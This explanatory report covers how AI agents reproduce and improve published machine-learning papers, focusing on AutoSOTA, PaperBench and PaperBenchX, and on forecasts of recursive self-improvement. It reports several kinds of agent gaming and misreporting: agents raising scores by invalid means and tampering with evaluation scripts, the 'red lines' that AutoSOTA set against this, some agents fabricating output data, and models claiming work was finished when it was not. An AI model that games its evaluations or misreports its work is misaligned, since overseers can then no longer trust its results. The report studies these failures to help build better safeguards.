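# Automating AI research and development: how well agents reproduce and improve published models, and what this means for forecasts

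## What does it mean for AI to do AI research?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by a Georgetown University centre, includes in this work data collection, new algorithms and training procedures, better hardware and new tools for models to use. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. AI companies now hand a growing part to their own models, which write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the models in some projects also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

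AI R&D automation is the transfer of this work from people to AI systems. The term covers a programmer who accepts a line of code suggested by a model, and it would also cover a company in which no person does research. Much of the public evidence is about agents doing something between these extremes. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, running commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. It takes a published machine-learning paper, gets the main experiment running and searches for changes that raise the score. How much this implies about AI R&D as a whole depends on how much of the work such a paper contains.

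### From an idea to a score

Most machine-learning papers are empirical, meaning their central claim rests on an experiment. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) built *RECLAIM*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures whether agents can reproduce papers. They classified 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences, and found that only 5% were non-empirical.

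SharpZO, a paper in their benchmark, shows the usual steps. It starts from an idea about vision-language models, which connect images with text. Adapting such a model to a new task normally means working backwards through the network to calculate how each of its settings should change. The SharpZO method only runs the model forwards and looks at what comes out. The researchers then write code for the method, choose data, train, and measure the result on a test set, which is a collection of examples that they keep out of training so that the score reflects performance on new cases. Here the test set consists of satellite images, and in the configuration that Salunkhe and colleagues selected, the method labels 79.42% of them correctly. Finally, the paper compares its scores with those of earlier methods. (Researchers usually set aside a further portion of the data, the validation set, for choosing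 between versions as they work. If they used the test set for this, they would gradually fit the method to it.)

The best published score on a given task and measure is the state of the art, or SOTA. Researchers often aim to beat it, but *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), written by the organisers of a reproducibility programme at NeurIPS 2019, points out that it is hard to tell whether the feature credited with a higher score is what raised it. Researchers use "baseline" loosely for any earlier method in a comparison table. Here it means the score of the original method, measured again on the experimenter's own machines before any change. Hardware, software versions and the random numbers that start a training run can all shift a score a little, so a gain over the published figure may come from these differences. Comparing with the baseline at least keeps the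 machines the same.

### Why rerunning someone else's paper is hard

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of empirical papers at five conferences with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. An earlier study that it draws on reproduced 86% of papers with both, but only 33% of papers with open data alone. Even papers with open code often omit the trained weights (the numbers a model has learned), so anyone checking the result must train the model again. Among the NeurIPS 2025 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues classified, 33% came with code, data and weights, another 44% lacked the weights, and 13% had no code.

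Code that worked for its authors may fail on another machine because it needs a particular version of a library or a file that only they have. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites one study in which only 25% of a set of R research files ran at the first attempt, and another in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks, a common format for research code, did not document the outside software they needed. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), who built *AutoSOTA*, an agent system for improving published methods, describe similar problems with missing scripts, undocumented data preparation and file paths that exist only on the author's computer.

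An agent that keeps fixing errors until the program finishes can still end up with a result from the wrong experiment. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 7,553 user complaints about the code of 1,149 machine-learning papers. In every conference track they examined, 52% to 59% of the complaints were about what they call "silent wrong setup": the program may run without errors, but its configuration, data or trained model differs from what the paper describes. They selected only papers with at least one complaint, so these figures describe the mix of problems, not how common problems are.

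Without the code, anyone reproducing a paper has to rely on its text. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, attempted 255 papers without using their authors' code and reproduced 162. Raff recalled that the failures involved ambiguous notation, missing steps, and unstated "minor" settings that made a big difference to the results. This account is an impression from memory, because Raff kept no record of the causes, but later evidence supports it. Salunkhe and colleagues could take the computing time an experiment needs directly from the paper in only 20 of their 100 cases, and for seven papers a setting in the released files contradicted the text.

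### A ladder of tasks

"Doing AI research" can refer to at least five tasks, ordered here from the one where the agent has to decide the least to the one where it has to decide the most.

1. Rerun released code. The agent must get the authors' program to work and to give the reported result. In one *RECLAIM* run, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash met a package that would not install on the cluster and rebuilt it from source. When the authors' scoring program then ran out of memory, the agent rewrote that too and checked the new version against the original. On another paper it swapped the package for a substitute that it had not validated, and the grader disqualified the result.

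2. Rebuild a method from the paper. The agent writes the code anew from the text. The best-known test is PaperBench, which has agents replicate 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference without the authors' code. Graders score each attempt against a detailed checklist that the original authors helped to write.

3. Improve a finished method. The agent starts from something that works and tries to raise its score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, let their system AiScientist work for 23 hours on a competition task, detecting insults in text. It went through 74 rounds of experiments without human help and raised its score from 0.903 to 0.982. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random insult above a random harmless comment. It comes from validation data, which also guided the search, so it may overstate the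 final version somewhat. AutoSOTA applies the same kind of search to published papers.

4. Choose a new question and answer it. The AI Scientist and similar systems go from an idea through experiments to a written manuscript. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a test of 45 manuscripts from six such systems. An automated review accepted ten, and human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten.

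5. Run the development of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. No public example shows AI doing all of this, but the developers of a smaller-profile project, *ZGCM-1* (2026), rated how independently AI worked on each part of building a foundation model, a general model that others can adapt. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4 of 5, where AI plans and carries out work within goals that people set. Designing the architecture and the learning algorithm sat at level 2 and never rose above level 3.

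The order does not match difficulty very well. Improving a method can be easier than rebuilding one, because an agent with working code and a score can find out within minutes or hours whether a change helped. An agent that rebuilds a method from text may not learn for a long time which of its guesses was wrong. The biggest change between rungs 3 and 4 is who picks the question. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a system that runs experiments within a question people have set and one that forms its own questions within a broad field.

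Toner and colleagues roughly divide the work between research engineers and research scientists, a split that fits the ladder. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor the runs, fix bugs and build datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and decide which ideas get computing time. The first two rungs are mostly engineering. Rung 5 requires both kinds of work on many projects at once, with a limited supply of computers shared among them.

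### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a program around it, the scaffold (many papers say "harness"), which gives it tools, memory, roles and a workflow. In the simplest case, the scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model stops or the budget runs out. Salunkhe and colleagues kept their scaffold close to this minimum. Each agent received the paper, links to whatever the authors had released, a target result, a command line and an allowance of processor time.

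AiScientist is a more elaborate scaffold, in which a coordinating agent assigns work to specialists that read the paper, rank the tasks, write the code or run the experiments. The agents leave plans, logs and diagnoses in shared files, so that one called in ten hours later can see what has already failed. Chen and colleagues tested AiScientist on PaperBench, which scores an attempt by the weighted share of the checklist it meets. With Gemini-3-Flash, AiScientist scored 30.5 at $15.67 per paper, while the best of the simpler scaffolds scored 20.6 at $27.44. GLM-5 scored 33.7 in AiScientist, ahead of GPT-5.5, which scored 29.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

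The people who built the system reported these results, and grading one full pass over the 20 papers cost about $832, which limited how often they could repeat it. Still, a ten-point difference from the scaffold alone is large. A benchmark score measures a model and its scaffold together, so a low score may be due to the scaffold as much as the model.

### From search spaces to whole repositories

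Researchers were automating parts of machine-learning research long before agents existed. The simplest form is automated tuning of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how large a step the model takes at each update. A person lists the settings and their permitted values, and a program tries combinations and keeps the best. Architecture search extended this to the design of the network itself. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks piece by piece. Their program built and trained each described network, measured its accuracy on validation data, and adjusted the controller to make high-accuracy descriptions more likely. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), architecture search became a mainstream topic after this work got competitive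 results on standard image and text benchmarks. Other groups searched at random or with methods that imitate evolution.

All of these methods pick from a search space that people define in advance. If the space contains filter sizes and layer counts, the search can find a better filter size, but it cannot detect a bug in the data preparation or replace the training objective. Language models that write code loosened this limit, since almost any part of an experiment is code. According to Anthropic's account, relayed in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), people wrote all the code before 2023, then worked with chatbots, then with coding agents, and now with agents that delegate to other agents. Systems such as SWE-agent and OpenHands can edit a whole repository, the collection of files behind a piece of software. However, AutoResearch, a recent and influential design, still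 lets the agent change only one module in an environment that people have prepared.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems improve AI systems and each generation is better at producing the next. Architecture search does not fit this definition, because it produced better networks without improving the search procedure. *ReSI* (2026) gives the example of AIDE², which rewrites the code of a research agent and, whenever it accepts a rewrite, uses the new agent as the starting point for the next round. In another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress that repeated optimisation does not count on its own, and find that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. AISI notes that people often use the term to mean full automation, with no human involvement. However, improvements could still compound with people involved,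 and could stall under full automation.

### Why forecasters care

Forecasts of AI often extend a past trend, which works if the process behind the trend stays roughly the same. That process may change if AI does more and more of the work that produces better AI, and past trends could then understate future progress. The idea dates back at least to 1964, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Recent reports have tried to measure AI's contribution. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation GovAI (2026), cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI completed 26% of its internal AI R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment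 of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the change. Predicting whether such a speed-up will feed on itself requires a model of the feedback loop, and experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether to expect acceleration or a plateau. They also doubted that new data would settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI R&D works.

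## How does an agent system turn a published paper into improved code?

AutoSOTA has the fullest public description of any system that tries to beat a finished paper's score. Researchers at Tsinghua University and three other Chinese institutions released it in April 2026. It takes a conference paper as input and produces a complete repository that other people can run.

Li and colleagues divide this work among eight agents. They argue that a single agent would fail on a job this long, because the record of installation errors, edits and results would outgrow what a model can read at once, and early mistakes would compound. Some of the eight do work of their own, while others are closer to a memory or a set of rules for the agent that does the work.

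### Preparing the paper

AgentResource collects the materials, starting from the paper lists of eight AI conferences. A language model picks out the papers whose main contribution is a new method tested against earlier ones. The agent looks for a link to the code near the front of each paper, follows links to project websites, and scans the whole document if that fails. If it finds several repositories, a language model chooses the one that looks official. A final check covers the abstract, the list of files and the opening of the repository's instructions. It is deliberately lenient and rejects only repositories that are plainly empty or that list the code as coming later.

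The agent also has to find the datasets and trained weights. Before downloading anything, it lists the address, type and estimated size of each file. Papers drop out at this stage if their total download is too large or of unknown size, which prevents a single enormous dataset from holding up the queue.

AgentObjective then writes a checklist for judging the reproduction. PaperBench relied on the original authors for its checklists, which would take far too long for hundreds of papers, so AutoSOTA generates them automatically as a tree. The top item, "reproduce the whole paper", carries all the weight. A language model divides it into branches, such as matching the results, implementing the method and configuring the environment, and shares the weight among them. It then splits each branch into smaller pass-or-fail items until an item's weight falls below a minimum or the tree reaches its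 maximum depth. The model receives only the abstract, introduction and table of contents near the top of the tree, the method section and tables further down, and the code at the bottom.

A tree like this can help locate a failure. If the final score is wrong, the lower items should show whether the fault lies in the data preparation or the model. However, Li and colleagues write that the current version of AutoSOTA relies mainly on the branch about matching results, and they accept that this may miss differences in how the program works. A reproduction could therefore pass with the right number from the wrong setup.

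### Getting the original to run

AgentInit builds the software environment in a Docker container, which holds its own copy of every library a program needs, so one paper's requirements cannot interfere with another's. The agent works through a fixed list of steps. It identifies the right version of the repository, builds the container, checks that programs inside can use the GPU and that the library versions are compatible, and finds the script and settings behind the reported result. It has ready-made procedures for these steps, including one for building the container by hand if the automatic tool fails. If the repository lacks a script, AgentInit may write one, but it may not change how the paper evaluates its method or divides its data.

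A debugging agent can easily use up its whole budget on one package that won't install. To prevent this, AgentMonitor runs outside the main loop, reads the commands and their output as they appear, and estimates which stage the work has reached. If the main agent keeps trying to install the same failing package, or produces a lot of output without making progress, AgentMonitor gives it general advice, such as to build the container by hand or to abandon the fix and report a failure. The main agent works out the details. AgentMonitor also enforces the time limit and shuts down programs that have stopped responding.

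AgentFix repairs errors, relying mainly on a memory of past failures. When an error matches a known type, the agent has to look up the stored procedure before it tries anything else. These procedures cover, for example, failed package installations and downloads, which must come from mirror sites because the containers have no direct internet access. For each failure, the memory holds a simplified description of the error, the fixes that the agent tried and what happened. This is meant to stop the agent from alternating between two fixes that have both already failed, which is a common problem. Part of the memory carries over from one paper to the next, which makes sense because code for papers that use the same libraries tends to fail in the same ways. Li and colleagues also list many other error types, from full disks to corrupted files, but they describe these as an extension of the design,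 so it is unclear how many of them the system handles today.

### The search for a better score

Once the original method runs, the system searches for improvements. AgentIdeator proposes changes, AgentScheduler runs the experiments, and AgentSupervisor supplies the rules for what counts as a valid improvement. Li and colleagues divide the process into five phases, numbered 0 to 4.

In Phase 0, the system measures the baseline by saving the unmodified code, running the full evaluation and recording the score as iteration 0. For one stock-forecasting paper, the unmodified code had an average error of 17.127, compared with 17.411 in the paper.

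In Phase 1, the agent reads the repository and writes a map of it. The map describes what the important files do, how the evaluation works and how long one evaluation takes. It also lists the "hard constraints", the things that no later change may touch. The agent then works from the map and looks up specific passages of code when it needs them, instead of rereading the whole repository. Its long-term memory consists of three files: the map, a report on the relevant literature, which AgentIdeator requests from a separate research model, and a library of ideas with the outcome of each attempt. If the model's working memory resets, the agent can use these files to continue its work.

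In Phase 2, the agent fills the idea library with at least ten ideas. It tags each one PARAM for a change to a setting, CODE for a change to the program, or ALGO for a change to the algorithm, and notes the idea's priority, its risk and what it assumes about the code. The list is meant to mix safe tuning with riskier restructuring. Before any experiment starts, the agent checks every idea against the validity rules and marks it as cleared or rejected.

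In each iteration of the Phase 3 loop, the agent reviews recent results, chooses an idea, saves a snapshot of the code, makes the change, runs the evaluation, fixes any errors, records the score and updates the library. The snapshots use Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. If a change keeps crashing, the agent restores the snapshot so that the next experiment doesn't include a half-finished edit. If a change gets the best score so far, a script moves a marker to that version.

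The loop stops after a maximum number of iterations, or earlier if the score passes a target. In the summaries on the project's code page, Li and colleagues mention targets of 2% for several papers and runs of about 10 to 16 iterations. Passing the target does not seem to force the loop to stop. On a vehicle-routing paper, the system had to bring a measure of inefficiency below 0.8957%, and it reached 0.444% after several different kinds of change.

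In Phase 4, the system returns to the best version, evaluates it once more and exports the code with its container. AgentScheduler processes many papers in parallel, with two GPUs for each, and saves its state to disk so the queue can resume after a crash.

### Forcing a structural idea

Agents in a loop like this tend to drift towards adjusting numbers. A new learning rate takes one line of code and rarely breaks anything, whereas a new loss function may take several attempts before it runs. AutoSOTA has a rule to counter this. At the start of each iteration, the agent checks the tags of the previous three iterations. If all three were PARAM, it may not choose from the library and must come up with a new structural idea based on the experimental results so far. Li and colleagues call this the "Leap Path".

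A structural change often lowers the score at first because the old settings no longer suit the new design, so an ordinary search would discard it immediately. If the first result does not beat the record, AutoSOTA gives the agent a "honeymoon period" of up to five more iterations to debug and adjust the new version. If it still falls short, the agent goes back to the best version from before the change.

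An unsuccessful leap can take up six iterations, half of a run of twelve. The rule also depends on the agent's own tags, so if the agent tagged a minor adjustment as CODE, the count would reset and the agent could go on tuning.

### The red lines

An agent that can edit a whole repository can also edit the part that computes the score. Li and colleagues write that in their early experiments, agents raised scores by invalid means more often than they had expected. AgentSupervisor is their answer. It consists mainly of these rules, which they call red lines:

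1. The settings of the evaluation stay fixed. If the paper reports an average over several runs, for example, the agent may not report the best run.
2. The agent may not edit the evaluation script or the code that computes the score.
3. Predictions must come from actually running the model. The agent may not overwrite them or write the expected answers into the code.
4. A gain on the main measure may not come with a significant loss on the other measures in the paper.
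5. The division into training and test data stays as the paper defines it, and no test data may enter training, fine-tuning or calibration.
6. The agent may not alter, filter, relabel or resample the data in a way that would change what the evaluation measures.
7. The agent must identify and follow any constraints specific to the paper, such as how much history a forecasting model may look at.

The paper says there are six rules, lists these seven, and later has the agent check "all eight". The diagram in an earlier version by Li and colleagues also has seven, and neither version explains what an eighth would be. This may only be an editing mistake, but anyone rebuilding the system would have to guess whether a rule is missing.

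AutoSOTA applies the rules at four points. In Phase 1, the agent must list the constraints specific to the paper before it considers improvements. After Phase 2, it fills in an audit table that checks every idea against every rule, and a single violation rules an idea out. On the Leap Path, the agent drafts three candidate ideas and checks each one, since they did not exist during the audit. Finally, the agent's main instructions include the rules as absolute prohibitions that take priority over the score.

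All four act on the ideas or the instructions. As Li and colleagues describe it, none inspects the code the agent then writes, and the agent that needs an idea cleared also clears it. An idea that looks harmless in the library can still break a rule once it becomes code. The rules failed on some papers, and in May 2026 the project updated its command-line tool to help protect evaluation scripts from tampering.

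### One paper through the loop

*Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines which moral values language models encode. Asking a model directly is unreliable because the answer depends on the wording of the question, and the model may just repeat norms from its training data. The researchers instead used word associations, which are the words that come to mind in response to another word. These form a graph in which each word is a point and frequent associations make strong connections. A program starts with words whose moral meaning is known and spreads moral scores along the connections to the rest.

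The target in AutoSOTA's run was the correlation between the graph's scores and the reference scores for one moral dimension, care, where 1 would be a perfect match. The released code gave a baseline of 0.4577. Under the red lines, the agent could change how scores spread through the graph, but not how the program computes the correlation, and it could not drop words that fit badly.

The first change was to the strength of the connections. The original code used raw counts, so a few very common word pairs dominated the graph. AutoSOTA replaced each count x with log(1 + x), applied three times in a row. After this change, the connection for a pair of words that occurs 100 times is only about 2.4 times as strong as for a pair that occurs once. The correlation rose to 0.4749, and this increase made up 44% of the total gain.

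Next, AutoSOTA tuned how far the scores spread. The original rule multiplies the starting scores by (I − αT)⁻¹, where T is a table of the connection strengths, I leaves the scores as they are, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The formula is easier to follow when written out as a sum:

(I − αT)⁻¹ = I + αT + α²T² + α³T³ + …

Each word keeps its own score and adds α times the contribution from its direct neighbours, α² times the contribution from words two steps away, and so on. A contribution from five steps away has a weight of 0.42 when α is 0.84, but only 0.001 when α is 0.25. Li and colleagues say that a better α helped, but they give no score for this change alone.

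The last change replaced the single pass with six passes in a row, using α values of 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.68, 0.49 and 0.25. This brought the correlation to 0.4970, 8.59% above the baseline. Li and colleagues describe the result as a filter that picks up meaning at several distances. Multiplying out the six formulas shows that the new rule relies much more on a word's surroundings. In a single pass, the direct neighbours always count for less than the word itself, but after six passes their combined weight is 3.88, the sum of the six α values, against 1 for the word itself. The decreasing order of the values should make no difference, because all six formulas use the same table T and give the same product in any order, unless the code does something else to the scores between passes.

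These edits go beyond ordinary hyperparameter tuning, and a person can follow the reason for each. It is harder to say how much they improve the method in general. Six values specified to two decimal places look tuned against the score, and Li and colleagues do not mention a separate set of words for choosing them. They also give no results for the other moral dimensions, although their summary says that the new procedure "emphasizes the Care axis". Without those results, a reader cannot tell whether the change respects the fourth red line.

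### Narrower designs

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, searches differently. It keeps a database of programs, has language models write variations on them, scores each variation automatically and adds the results to the database. It works on single algorithms or mathematical functions. Scoring one is quick and gives the same answer each time, so the system can try many variations and discard most of them.

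Li and colleagues excluded papers whose experiment took more than four GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI processor), but each trial in AutoSOTA is still a complete machine-learning experiment. With a dozen trials, random changes would have almost no chance of improving the code. The system therefore reads the code and the literature before it changes anything, and its success depends heavily on whether the language model can tell a promising idea from a poor one.

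Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, is closer to AutoSOTA's Phase 3 than to the whole system. An agent runs experiments on the training code of nanochat, a small language model, using one GPU. It reads the logs, changes the code and tries again. Because a person prepares the environment, autoresearch needs no counterpart to AgentResource, AgentInit or AgentFix. That person can also keep the evaluation outside the one module that the agent may edit, which makes the rules easier to enforce. AutoSOTA lacks this protection because it gives its agents access to the whole repository, so it has to rely on the red lines instead.

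### Designs for longer or less certain work

AiScientist, the system that worked on one competition task for 23 hours, receives a paper or a task description and usually has to build everything itself, without a finished repository to start from. Chen and colleagues consider memory the main difficulty in such a long project, so the system's specialist agents pass on their work through shared files, which serve as the project's official record.

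Agents can add to the files that log experiments and failures, but they can't erase evidence from them. They can revise plans and analyses, whose older versions stay available, and they can change short-lived notes freely. The coordinating agent sees only brief summaries and an index of the files, while the specialist agents open whatever they need. AutoSOTA's map, literature report and idea library serve the same purpose with fewer files.

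The effect appears late in a run. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of competition-style machine-learning tasks, OpenAI's Codex improved faster than AiScientist in the first few hours and then levelled off, while AiScientist kept improving. On PaperBench, AiScientist's higher-scoring attempts spent a larger share of their steps checking results and a smaller share running experiments than its lower-scoring attempts did.

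*AutoReproduce* (Zhao, Sang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reproduces an experiment from the paper's text but does not try to improve on the result. A typical paper leaves out much of what a reader needs because everyone in the subfield already knows it, such as the usual way to prepare a certain dataset. AutoReproduce looks for this knowledge in the papers that the target paper cites. One agent picks the three most relevant references, giving priority to the methods that the paper compares itself with. It downloads and summarises them and finds their code. A second agent selects the useful files, and each summary paired with its code serves as an example for writing the new program.

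To check the agent's selection, Zhao and colleagues had experts choose five key references for each paper. The experts' top choice was among the agent's three in 77% of cases. The agent first tests the program it writes on small samples of data and stops training early, so most errors show up in this trial run before the full training starts.

### Which parts make a difference?

Li and colleagues do not report removing any of AutoSOTA's eight agents and running the system again, which would show whether each one matters. They also did not run a simpler agent on the same papers, so one agent with a good model and the same budget might find many of the same improvements. The other two teams did run tests of this kind.

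| System | Measure | Part removed | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiScientist | PaperBench score | Shared files | 33.7 | 27.3 |
| AiScientist | Share of MLE-Bench Lite tasks with a medal | Shared files | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| AutoReproduce | Score on the code-only version of PaperBench | Cited papers and their code | 48.5 | 44.1 |
| AutoReproduce | Gap to the reference result (lower is better) | Cited papers and their code | 31.6% | 39.6% |
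| AutoReproduce | Gap to the reference result (lower is better) | Comparing the code with the paper and correcting it | 31.6% | 36.4% |
| AutoReproduce | Gap to the reference result (lower is better) | The same, and debugging | 31.6% | 88.8% |

In tests by Chen and colleagues, AiScientist without its shared files still produced valid submissions and won about as many bronze medals on MLE-Bench Lite, but fewer silver and gold. A lasting record therefore seems to matter less for getting code to run than for improving it over many rounds, which is also what AutoSOTA uses its files for. Even without the files, AiScientist scored 4.7 points more on PaperBench than a simple agent with the same model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the division into specialists. That is plausible, but the two systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison isolates the effect of the specialists less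 cleanly than the other test isolates the effect of the files.

Debugging has the largest effect in the table. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap as the difference between the agent's result and the reference result, divided by the larger of the two, and counted a program that did not run as a gap of 100%. Without debugging or correction, the average gap was close to 100%. Yet a language model that graded the same code by reading it scored it 68.3, almost as high as the 70.0 for the full system. Code can look like a faithful reproduction and still not run, which supports AutoSOTA's use of three of its eight agents for setup, monitoring and repair.

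The benefit of tracing cited papers is smaller and less certain. Zhao and colleagues measured the gaps on only 13 papers, with one run per paper, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The figures show signs of noise. For no obvious reason, the reading-based grade was lower when they removed only the correction step (65.8) than when they also removed debugging (68.3). Still, removing the cited papers also lowered the score on PaperBench, with a different model.

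These results indirectly support AutoSOTA's stored files, its repair work and perhaps its use of the literature. They provide no evidence about its more unusual parts: the memory of failures that carries over between papers, the monitor, the red lines and the forced leaps. The leap rule would be fairly easy to test by running the same papers with and without it for an equal number of iterations. The test would have to count the time lost in failed honeymoon periods as well as the gains from successful leaps.

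## How reliably can agents reproduce a paper's results?

AutoSOTA starts from released code, but most reproduction tests require the agent to write the code from the paper's text. OpenAI published the best-known of these tests, PaperBench, in April 2025, and later tests reuse much of its design.

### PaperBench in 2025

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave each agent one of 20 papers from ICML 2024, with some clarifications from its authors, and asked for a repository containing one script that reruns the experiments. The agent could browse the web but was not allowed to open the original code. The researchers searched the logs for forbidden web addresses and scored 10 of the 646 runs as zero. They also ran each finished repository's script on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers that an agent had typed in.

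The checklists contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, an average of about 416 per paper. Some concern the code, some whether an experiment ran, and some whether the result matches the paper. The rubric score is the weighted share of requirements met, so an agent can earn substantial credit for code that never produces the right result.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main test, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. Most models often ended their runs early, either reporting that the work was finished or stopping at a problem they hadn't solved. When the researchers changed the instructions and removed the option to stop early, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%.

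For comparison, eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the papers, with three attempts at each. On three of these papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. Taking the best of three attempts favours the humans a little. Still, even their best attempts missed more than half of the weighted requirements on average, so a low score on this test doesn't necessarily mean poor work.

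### What the 93.0% score measures

In August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max with a reported PaperBench score of 93.0%. On the model's page, Alibaba's Qwen team lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.5%, Fable 5 at 88.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.3%. According to a note below the results, the team used a variant called PaperBench Code-Dev, had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the attempts, and averaged three runs of up to 12 hours each.

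In Code-Dev, the judge reads the submitted code, but nobody runs it to check its results. The judge grades only the requirements about whether the code seems to implement the method correctly. The 2025 baseline is therefore o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, not the 21.0% from the full test.

An increase from 43.4% to 93.0% in 16 months is still very large, and models from three companies now score close to 90% or above. But code can look right without producing the result, as the AutoReproduce tests showed, and Starace and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between o1's scores on the two versions. AiScientist scored only about a third on the full version. The gap has several causes, since AiScientist used older models than Qwen3.8-Max and the judges and budgets differed. Even so, writing plausible code now looks much easier than using it to reproduce the paper's results.

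The papers' age is another reason for doubt. The original code for almost all of them is online, and Starace and colleagues warned that later models might have learned solutions from it during training. Alibaba (2026) wrote in its launch announcement that Qwen3.8-Max had reproduced published experiments and devised methods that outperformed those in the original papers, but it did not name the papers or report the scores.

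### PaperBenchX

Agents score much lower on *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a test published in October 2026 by researchers at the company UniPat AI. It takes one key experiment from each of 93 papers in electromagnetics, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. Agents have to use specialist software, such as Ansys HFSS for simulating antennas or Quantum ESPRESSO for calculating the properties of materials. Each task was included only after an expert had completed it within the limits on time and computing power, so none is impossible.

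The agent receives the paper, a description of what to reproduce and the software. When it finishes, the evaluators delete its output files and run its program again from scratch without internet access. They grade only what this second run produces. A typical task has 38 criteria, divided into three stages:

- Modelling covers the scientific setup, such as the shape of an antenna and the settings of the simulation.
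- Execution covers whether the required calculations ran properly and left records.
- Validation covers whether the results support the paper's claim.

An attempt counts as a full reproduction if its weighted score is above 90%, which is slightly looser than requiring every part to be right. Even so, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%). The ten combinations of model and scaffold made 930 attempts, of which 80 passed. These covered 22 tasks, and no model fully reproduced any of the other 71.

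Scores varied widely between fields. The average rubric score was 84% in computational materials science, which has only four tasks, and 34% for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces. An overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which fields the test includes.

### Where the attempts fail

Averaged over all models, the scores were 63% for modelling, 62% for execution and 43% for validation. The agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution in 304 attempts, but only 53 of these were full reproductions.

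One task involved eight small antennas that have to work together inside a phone. GPT-6 Astra's simulations ran properly and met several secondary criteria, but the antennas did not perform as the paper reported. The agent had recorded one critical length as a parameter but never used it in the simulated antenna. The journalist 黄 (2026) reports in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left out a square in a formula on another antenna task. It also corrected the direction of a port after its last complete run, submitted the new version without running everything again, and scored zero on validation.

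These programs ran without crashing, much like the "silent wrong setups" in published code. Wu, Tu and colleagues recommend checking one small case before starting a large set of simulations, and stopping as soon as a value is missing or invalid. Other attempts produced no trustworthy result to judge, because the agent relied on saved results or stopped before submitting anything usable.

Other tests show the same gap between doing many of the steps and finishing the job. In *PRBench*, a test on physics papers, the best agent averaged 34%, and no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish. Some agents fabricated their output data. The research institute Ai2 (2026) reports that one agent on its AstaBench test often completed 60–70% of the required steps without finishing the task.

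### How can both figures be right?

The 93.0% and the 13.98% belong to different models, but three models took both tests:

| Model | PaperBench Code-Dev score | PaperBenchX rubric score | PaperBenchX full reproductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | 46.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 55.1% | 9.7% |
| Fable 5 | 88.8% | 58.0% | 11.8% |

The order of the three models is reversed. This is weak evidence, because there are only three models and Fable 5 refused 14% of the PaperBenchX tasks, which Opus 5 then attempted in its place. But a high score for code on machine-learning papers doesn't guarantee a high score for results in other fields.

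Part of the difference comes from how the tests count success. Suppose a reproduction has 27 requirements, and an agent meets each one 93% of the time, independently of the others. Its average rubric score will be 93%, but the chance that it meets all 27 is

0.93²⁷ ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. This is an illustration of how partial credit can hide a low rate of complete success. It does not reconcile the two tests, which use different papers, fields, judges and requirements.

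Scoring can't fully explain the models' low pass rates on PaperBenchX, because the benchmark allows some mistakes. With 38 equally weighted criteria, an attempt passes if it meets at least 35. An agent that met each criterion 93% of the time, independently, would pass about 73% of the time. The models do much worse because they miss far more of the criteria. GPT-6 Astra's average rubric score was 59%.

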